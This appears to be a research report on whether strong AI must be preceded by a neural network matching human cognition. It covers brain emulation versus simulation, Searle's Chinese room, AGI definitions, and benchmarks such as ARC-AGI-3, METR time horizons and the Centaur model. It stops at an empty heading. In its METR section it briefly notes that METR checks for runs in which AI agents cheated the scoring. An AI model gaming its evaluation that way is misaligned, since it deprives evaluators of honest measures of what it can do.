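# Human-level neural networks as a step towards strong AI: whether the step is necessary, how hard it is, and how its date is forecast

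## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has produced many systems that do one kind of work well. A much older ambition is a machine with the general ability of a human being, often called "strong AI." Some discussions of when strong AI will arrive assume that it will develop from a human-like neural network. The claim is that a neural network matching human cognition must exist before strong AI can.

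This claim seems to have no standard wording or single author. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a related argument, that we need to reverse-engineer the brain to understand the principles of human intelligence. His argument is about understanding, though, and it is possible to copy or equal something without understanding it.

The claim that strong AI needs a neural network matching human cognition has three versions, depending on what "matching" means. In the copying version, researchers would have to map a brain, rebuild it in software and run it. In the performance version, the network would have to equal people on tasks, whatever happens inside it. In the process version, it would have to arrive at answers the way people do, with their mistakes and hesitations.

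Mental arithmetic shows how much these differ. People take longer to work out seven times eight than two times three, and their wrong answers are often neighbouring entries in the multiplication table. A pocket calculator shows neither pattern. It does the task better than people but in a quite different way. A program that slowed down on the same sums and gave the same wrong answers would match the human process, even if its author knew nothing about nerve cells. A copied brain would also make these mistakes, because it would have the same machinery.

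### Neural networks and how they learn

A biological neural network is a set of nerve cells, or neurons, joined at contacts called synapses. A neuron adds up the signals from other cells, and when the total passes a threshold it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels on to further cells. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. A brain learns through this change, called plasticity. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives neuron counts ranging from between four and six in one tiny animal to an estimated 257 billion in the elephant. The elephant has more neurons than a human, so neuron count is a poor guide to ability.

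An artificial neural network is a mathematical model loosely based on this arrangement. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a connection strength, called a weight, adds up the results, usually passes the sum through a fixed curve, and sends the output to the next layer of units. What the network does depends on its weights. Training sets them by repeating a small correction a very large number of times, and nobody writes them in by hand.

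A single unit that adds its weighted inputs can illustrate the correction. Suppose its inputs are 1 and 2 and its weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so its output is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the squared error is (1 − 2)² = 1. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to each weight as 2 × (output − target) × input, so the slopes are −2 and −4. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the error, and the weight on the larger input has more effect. Training moves each weight slightly against its slope. With a step size of 0.05, the weights become 0.6 and 0.45, the output rises to 1.5, and the squared error falls to 0.25.

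This is gradient descent, and larger networks learn in the same way. But a weight deep inside a network affects the error only through the units that come after it. So an algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to find the slope for every weight.

A large language model, the kind of trained network behind chatbots, learns from stretches of text to predict the next word or fragment. The error is large when the network gave the true continuation a low probability. According to Donoso's *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers usually pre-train the model on a vast body of data, fine-tune it on selected examples of the intended use, and then tune it again on human judgements of its answers. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, whereas a brain keeps changing its synapses as it works.

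### Emulation and simulation

The literature calls a copy of a brain an emulation, and a network that has learned to produce the same outputs a simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator mimics a program or a machine by reproducing its low-level functions. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt their distinction. In their restatement, a simulation given the same inputs and initial conditions as a system matches its outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

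Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x that changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. A lookup table that stored the answer to every sum could simulate a calculator but would not emulate it.

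The strict form is too strict for brains because even three neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, that the model's error should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour would then be indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary contains far less information than anyone would need to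 work out the state of the writer's brain.

This thought experiment concerns one writer and one diary, which limits what it can show. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can answer many questions that no single diary covers. The bottleneck is an obstacle to recovering a particular mind from its output, but much less clearly an obstacle to equalling people at tasks, which is all the performance version requires. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company and wants developers to train models on brain recordings, also classes today's general-purpose models as simulations. In his account, they emulate no particular brain but simulate an idealised human cognition that combines wide knowledge with a helpful manner.

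Zanichelli and colleagues use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the minimum biological detail a model must contain to count as an emulation. They rate models on seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons present, plasticity, and neuromodulation (chemical signalling that alters how circuits behave). Typical artificial networks, with one type of neuron and no real representation of time, fall at the "pure simulation" end of several of these dimensions. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, because its faithfulness is judged separately by how well its predictions fit the biology. The researchers reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the original. Serious progress so far is confined to small animals such as worms and flies.

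The copying version requires only what Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success calls a "species generic" emulation, which produces the full range of human behaviour and has a human capacity to learn, but need not copy any particular person. They suppose that a team could build one from a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change, with little grasp of how the whole produces intelligence, though they concede that some functional understanding would be needed. So the copying version could come true while psychologists still disagree about how people think. The process version could come true through a good model of human reasoning that contains no neurons. This report uses "emulation" only in the biological sense and calls a model that matches human reasoning a "process match".

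### Two senses of strong AI

Sandberg and Bostrom put a "mind emulation", one that has subjective experience, near the top of the same scale, but they decline to examine it. The question of subjective experience belongs to an older meaning of "strong AI". In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) contrasted weak AI, the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind, with strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things.

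Searle argued that strong AI in this sense was false, using a thought experiment. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols by shape. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules and passes out answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He does everything that a program does without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. One common reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still understand nothing. Philosophers still dispute whether that answer succeeds.

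In another reply, which bears directly on the copying version, the program simulates the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the program with a man operating water pipes, in which every connection stands for a synapse. The system produces the right answers, but in his view neither the man nor the pipes understand them, because the pipes reproduce the formal pattern of the firings without the brain's causal power to produce mental states. Searle accepted that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think. But on his argument even a flawless brain emulation would not be strong AI in his sense if all it does is run a program.

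Searle's argument does not limit what a machine can do. He assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so someone can accept his argument and still expect machines that do every job a person does. Kurzweil instead used "strong" for a machine with the full range of human intelligence. From here on, "strong AI" means artificial intelligence with general ability at least equal to a human's, and Searle's sense will be labelled with his name.

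Most forecasters call strong AI in the ability sense artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about where to draw the line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. OpenAI's charter describes systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Another definition requires the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, and a stricter one requires systems that match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. High-level machine intelligence, a standard term in expert surveys, has meant both machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human and machines that outperform humans at every task. Sarma and colleagues also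 distinguish the moment when a capability exists from its deployment and its effects on society, and the claim about neural networks concerns only its existence.

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, is a higher bar than any of these. Some people who speak of a step towards strong AI mean a step towards superintelligence, and this difference affects the logic of the claim.

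If strong AI means only human-level ability, a network that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks is already strong AI, so it cannot also be a step towards it. The performance version then reduces to the trivial claim that strong AI must exist before strong AI can. A network that is good at many tasks and poor at others could still be a step, but "matching" would then mean much less. If the match must be complete, the only substantive claim left is that perhaps only a neural network can reach human level. That is different from claiming that a milestone must come first.

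The copying and process versions fare somewhat better. A working emulation of a human brain would also have human-level ability, so it would already be strong AI, at least for anyone who counts emulations as AI, though Sandberg and Bostrom list AI as a separate technology that might overtake brain emulation. But the copying version still restricts how the goal can be reached, because it rules out every other design as the earliest strong AI. The process version likewise rules out machines that reach human answers by inhuman means. If the goal is superintelligence, all three versions describe an intermediate stage, and one can ask whether it is avoidable.

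### What "must" means

"Must exist before" can describe several relations between a step and a goal. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, defines a necessary condition as one whose absence guarantees the absence of the thing it is a condition for. The strongest kind is logical. For example, a square must have four sides because of what "square" means, and no invention could change that.

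Other conditions are necessary only in practice. Swartz discusses a textbook list that includes good batteries among the conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player. Batteries are usually needed, but a mains adapter also works, so the strict requirement is a source of power. Some practical necessities are firmer. Water and oxygen, the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, are necessary for human life and have no apparent substitute. For the claim about AI, the question is whether a human-level network is strictly required, like the source of power, or replaceable, like the batteries.

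A step may also come before the goal without being needed for it, as breakfast comes before lunch but can be skipped. Or a step may be sufficient, meaning that it guarantees the goal whether or not other routes exist. In Swartz's example, an uneventful scheduled flight from Calgary to Vancouver is enough to get a traveller there, and so is the train. People who expect a human-level network to bring superintelligence soon afterwards are relying on something like sufficiency, and they could be right even if the network isn't necessary.

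These relations require different evidence. If a human-level network is necessary for strong AI, then the arrival of strong AI guarantees that such a network has existed, and a single strong AI built without one would refute the claim. But the existence of a human-level network would not guarantee strong AI. Even if the network did come first, that would not show it was necessary, since it could have come first without being needed.

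Logical necessity does not imply historical necessity, though the two are easily confused. Swartz notes that being over six feet tall is necessary for being six feet three. Similarly, anything that far exceeds human ability must have at least human ability, but something at human level need not have come earlier. A person who is six feet three was once exactly six feet, because people grow, while a statue cast at six feet three was never shorter. The argument that the human-level step is necessary depends on whether AI development is more like growing or casting, which is a factual question.

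The table reads "must" as necessity in practice and counts a brain emulation as AI.

| Version of the claim | If strong AI means human-level ability | If strong AI means superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The earliest machine with human-level general ability has to be a brain emulation. | Someone has to run an emulation of a human brain before any machine can far exceed the best humans. |
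| Performance | Strong AI has to exist before strong AI can, which is empty unless it means that only a neural network can reach human level. | A neural network has to equal people across cognitive tasks before any machine can far exceed the best of them. |
| Process | The earliest machine with human-level general ability has to be a network that reaches its answers the way people do. | A network has to think the way people do before any machine can far exceed the best humans. |

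## Trained networks measured against human performance

The performance version of the claim requires a network to equal people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Developers often announce that a large language model has beaten people on some test, but such a result means little without knowing how broad the test was and who the people were. Someone may be better at algebra than most adults but worse than every professional mathematician, and may also be unable to read a map.

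### Which people set the standard

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to compare AI systems with people. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones. For each faculty, testers would give a system many unpublished tasks, give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, and work out what share of the sample the system beats. The result would be a profile of ten percentiles.

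The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues chose adults because many real-world tasks need knowledge that people acquire late and mostly through schooling. A system below the sample's median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all of them would match almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues would still want to scrutinize even that system further, since no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

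The median standard is stricter than it sounds, because few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be (a half to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but many ordinary adults would still fail. A machine could therefore fail too and be at least as capable overall as many people.

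Burnell and colleagues show only hypothetical profiles and have not scored any real model. They consider existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also public, so their answers may have been in a model's training data. The framework tests whether a system matches human performance, regardless of how the system achieves it.

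### A score built from ten abilities

An earlier proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), includes scores. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by giving people many mental tests and finding groups of tests on which the same people did well. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. The paper leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and gives each of ten cognitive abilities a maximum of ten percentage points.

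| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
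| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal, or read quickly with understanding | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

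GPT-5 gets full marks in reading, writing and mathematics but zero for storing new memories. Its weights are fixed, so the network does not change during a conversation. Developers compensate by giving the model a large context window, the text it can take in at once, and supplying the earlier material again each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability makes up for a weak one. They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. They also see search tools as a way to make up for a model's unreliable recall of facts.

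A score of 100% is a higher bar than "well-educated" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which many university graduates have not. The method specifies tasks and leaves people to grade the systems by hand, so two graders could give the same model different scores. Burnell and colleagues count the method among existing efforts that lack a robust comparison with human performance.

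Other critics object to the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and doubts that anything unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) attributes the problem to the arithmetic mean, which lets high scores make up for low ones. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero would reduce GPT-5's total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

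There seems to be no later official score. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its scores for a frontier model from the original table. The 57% is for a model released in August 2025, and more recent systems would probably do better on at least some of the ten abilities.

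### What passing a Turing test shows

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 that doesn't rely on a list of abilities. A judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran two randomised, preregistered versions of the test on separate groups of participants. Each participant talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which one was human. If participants could not tell the difference, they would choose the AI system about half the time.

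Judges picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which had the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. They picked the two baseline systems much less often, GPT-4o 21% of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23%.

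Those last two results are a reason not to treat the win rate as a measure of ability. GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs and ELIZA can't, yet they fooled judges about equally often. A system does well on the test by seeming like an ordinary person in a short chat, so it may have to hide some abilities, such as answering hard sums instantly. Five minutes is also too short to show whether a system will remember the conversation next week. GPT-5, a later model from the same company as GPT-4.5, scored zero on that ability. Jones and Bergen showed that a trained network can match people at brief conversation, which many researchers once thought would require general intelligence, but the performance version requires much more.

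### Learning unfamiliar games

Tests of knowledge favour a network trained on most of the internet. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs reasoning tests, tries to avoid giving networks this advantage by using problems nobody has seen before. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 test consists of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in its 2025 competition scored 24% at $0.20 a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has since scored 85.0% at $1.87 a task. The gap between these scores overstates the progress because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, competition entries run under strict limits on computing power that do not apply to commercial models.

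ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player must work out the controls and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a human baseline drawn from about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. People can solve every game, though not necessarily every person solved them all. Because the baseline excludes players who got stuck on a level, the standard is somewhat higher than the average person's performance.

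In September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that sends each game screen to the model and returns the model's chosen action to the game. A language model keeps nothing from earlier requests unless the harness sends it again. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

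The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI had found something similar with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

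ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models fairly, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. Many reports mixed up the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product and 30.16% without it, but a vendor's test of its own product needs independent confirmation.

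It is debatable which of Astra's scores should be compared with human performance. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, though they admit this is a little like crediting a person with more intelligence for owning a calculator. A human player remembers the previous turn without writing it down. In that respect the Provider Adapter brings Astra's situation closer to a human player's, so the 99.9% score seems the better guide to whether Astra can learn these games.

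Astra also learned the games quickly. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected such efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledges that it did not. It still does not call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

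### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares models with skilled professionals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and it indicates how difficult the task is. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

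METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays people to attempt its tasks, more than a hundred of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and falls back on expert estimates where it has no reliable times. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task, checks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. A curve of this kind can be written as

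p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon is a quarter as long. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of just under ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

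The professionals average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and thinks its times overstate how long an expert would take in normal work. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do half of all tasks that take a person two hours. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

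In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The model completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that this result was for a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he wrote that the 80% chart has the same general shape but shows much lower performance, and that both charts cover only software work.

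The 16-hour warning is needed because of how the curve is fitted. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, there are almost no tasks beyond that point, and small changes in the data move the estimate a long way. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had already enlarged its set of tasks in January, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026), but Mythos soon reached the top of the larger set as well.

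The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for anyone interested in general ability. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits, and has found that the agents it tests do markedly worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar rates of improvement but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude (three orders of magnitude below 16 hours is about one minute).

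In November 2026, METR replaced its exhausted task set with one that has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is second-hand, but it fits the rapid growth METR had already measured.

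### Where trained networks still fall short

The same update reported tests of judgement, on which the models did badly. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

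OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar gap between tests and real work. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. These figures imply a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, whereas METR's tasks suggest about a week. The measures differ in several ways and OpenAI's task lengths are estimates, but measurement error alone can't easily explain a roughly tenfold difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes this as evidence that automatically scored tests select for tidy problems and greatly exaggerate what models can do at work.

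In July 2026 METR compared the research ability of people and AI agents by how much each must spend to achieve the same improvement. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people need about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. People were better value than all six models at budgets above $3,300, and better value than some of them at any budget. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable in principle, though many were not very original. All six models are older than Astra, so the newest systems may do better.

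Memory is harder to assess, because nobody has updated the memory score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that preserved reasoning can substitute for memory over a short period. But human testers got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, so the results are little evidence of how well a model can learn on the job over weeks. An employee who had to reread a project's whole history every morning could manage for a while, but the reading would soon take up the day.

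Learning from a few examples used to be a clear human advantage, but this is where the evidence has changed most. Astra needed fewer moves than people to master unfamiliar games. That count leaves out its earlier training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which is a fair objection to calling the network a more efficient learner overall. The objection matters less to whether the network matches human performance, because that depends on what the finished system can do.

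### Two readings of an uneven profile

Researchers call such a profile "jagged". On one reading, trained networks are nearly at human level and the remaining gaps are a short list of engineering problems. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which shares an author with *A Definition of AGI*, goes through the gaps one at a time, including vision and long-term memory. It notes that models still trail the average person on a test of spatial reasoning but are improving rapidly. Supporters of this reading can also cite GPT-5's score, double that of a model two years older, and how quickly Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3.

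Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". Marcus immediately complained that Huang had not defined the term, which was true. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that critics such as Marcus keep changing their requirements for AGI, which are closer to superintelligence than to ordinary human ability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI is already greatly speeding up research at Anthropic. She relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is difficult for outsiders to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

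The other reading is that the networks lack something essential, and that their success on tests hides this. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, so further gains in mathematics would do little for a system that cannot remember. Marcus makes a similar complaint about reliability, since a worker who fails half the time is of limited use even if the tasks are hard. He also credits much of the recent progress to conventional software around the networks, such as code interpreters and automatic checks. If he is right, some results that seem to show a network matching people come from a larger system that includes the network.

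The two readings differ over whether the remaining gaps will close in the same way as the earlier ones. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check the answers immediately. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research project to pursue, because the result may take years and experts may still disagree about it.

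There is some evidence that skill carries over from checkable tasks to messier ones. OpenAI's estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. But a person had already chosen and defined most of these tasks. The closest thing to a direct test of deciding what is worth doing came when METR asked models for new evaluations, and they produced nothing its staff could use.

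## Whether a network that performs like people thinks like people

Two people can earn the same score in a game by different methods, and psychologists use an experiment called the two-step task to tell the methods apart. In a simplified version, the player sends one of two spaceships to look for treasure. The red ship usually flies to the first planet and the blue ship to the second, but each sometimes flies to the other. The chance of finding treasure on each planet changes gradually.

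One method is habit, in which the player repeats a choice that led to treasure and abandons one that didn't, without thinking about planets. The other is planning, which uses knowledge of where each ship usually goes. Suppose the red ship strays to the second planet and finds treasure there. A habitual player picks the red ship again, while a planner switches to the blue one because it is more likely to reach the second planet. In the usual version of the task, the two methods earn about the same, so a player's choices after a stray flight show which method they used, but their total doesn't. Showing that a network uses the same method as people therefore requires much more detailed evidence than a test score.

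### Centaur's training and tests

Centaur is a language model retrained to choose as people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available Meta model with about 70 billion weights, and retrained it on Psych-101, a collection they assembled of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other topics. The researchers transcribed them into ordinary language by hand, so that each text contains one participant's whole session, including the instructions, the events of each round and every response.

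Retraining added new weights to Llama without changing the original ones. A layer that normally computes XW, where X is its input and W its table of weights, instead computes XW + αXL₁L₂. L₁ and L₂ are small tables of new weights, and α scales their effect. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W would have a million entries, while L₁ (eight columns) and L₂ (eight rows) would have 16,000 in total. Across the whole network, retraining added 0.15% as many weights as Llama already had. Training adjusted the new weights to predict the participants' responses and ignored errors on the rest of the text. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics chip, and training stopped there.

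Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Their score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% (e^−0.44), against 56% for the original Llama. Centaur also beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

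They then tried experiments that were not in the training data. One replaced the spaceships of the two-step task with magic carpets. Another was a gambling game with three options, which none of the gambling games in Psych-101 had. A third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, because Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning.

| Test (lower is better) | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
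|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Some of these margins exaggerate Centaur's advantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit their models to each participant separately, whereas this comparison used one set of parameters for everyone. In the three-option game, the specialised model used parameters from a two-option game, and its score of 0.98 is hardly better than the 1.10 expected from guessing evenly.

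Next the researchers let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In the two-step task some runs looked like habit, some like planning and some like a mixture, much as people's do. In another study the task was to predict the moves of other players. Centaur reached 64% accuracy when those players were human but only 35% when they were artificial, and human participants had shown the same weakness. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure belongs to this one.)

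Centaur also helped to predict how long people took to respond. People tend to answer more slowly when several options seem about equally good, so the researchers used the spread of Centaur's probabilities to predict nearly 4 million response times. The statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% using Llama's probabilities and 77% using those of the psychological models. These percentages include variation that the analysis attributed to differences between groupings in the data, typically individual participants, so Centaur's probabilities alone explain less than 87%. Centaur does about the same amount of computing for easy and hard choices, so the result relates human response times to the network's uncertainty, not to its processing time.

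### Predicting choices and making them

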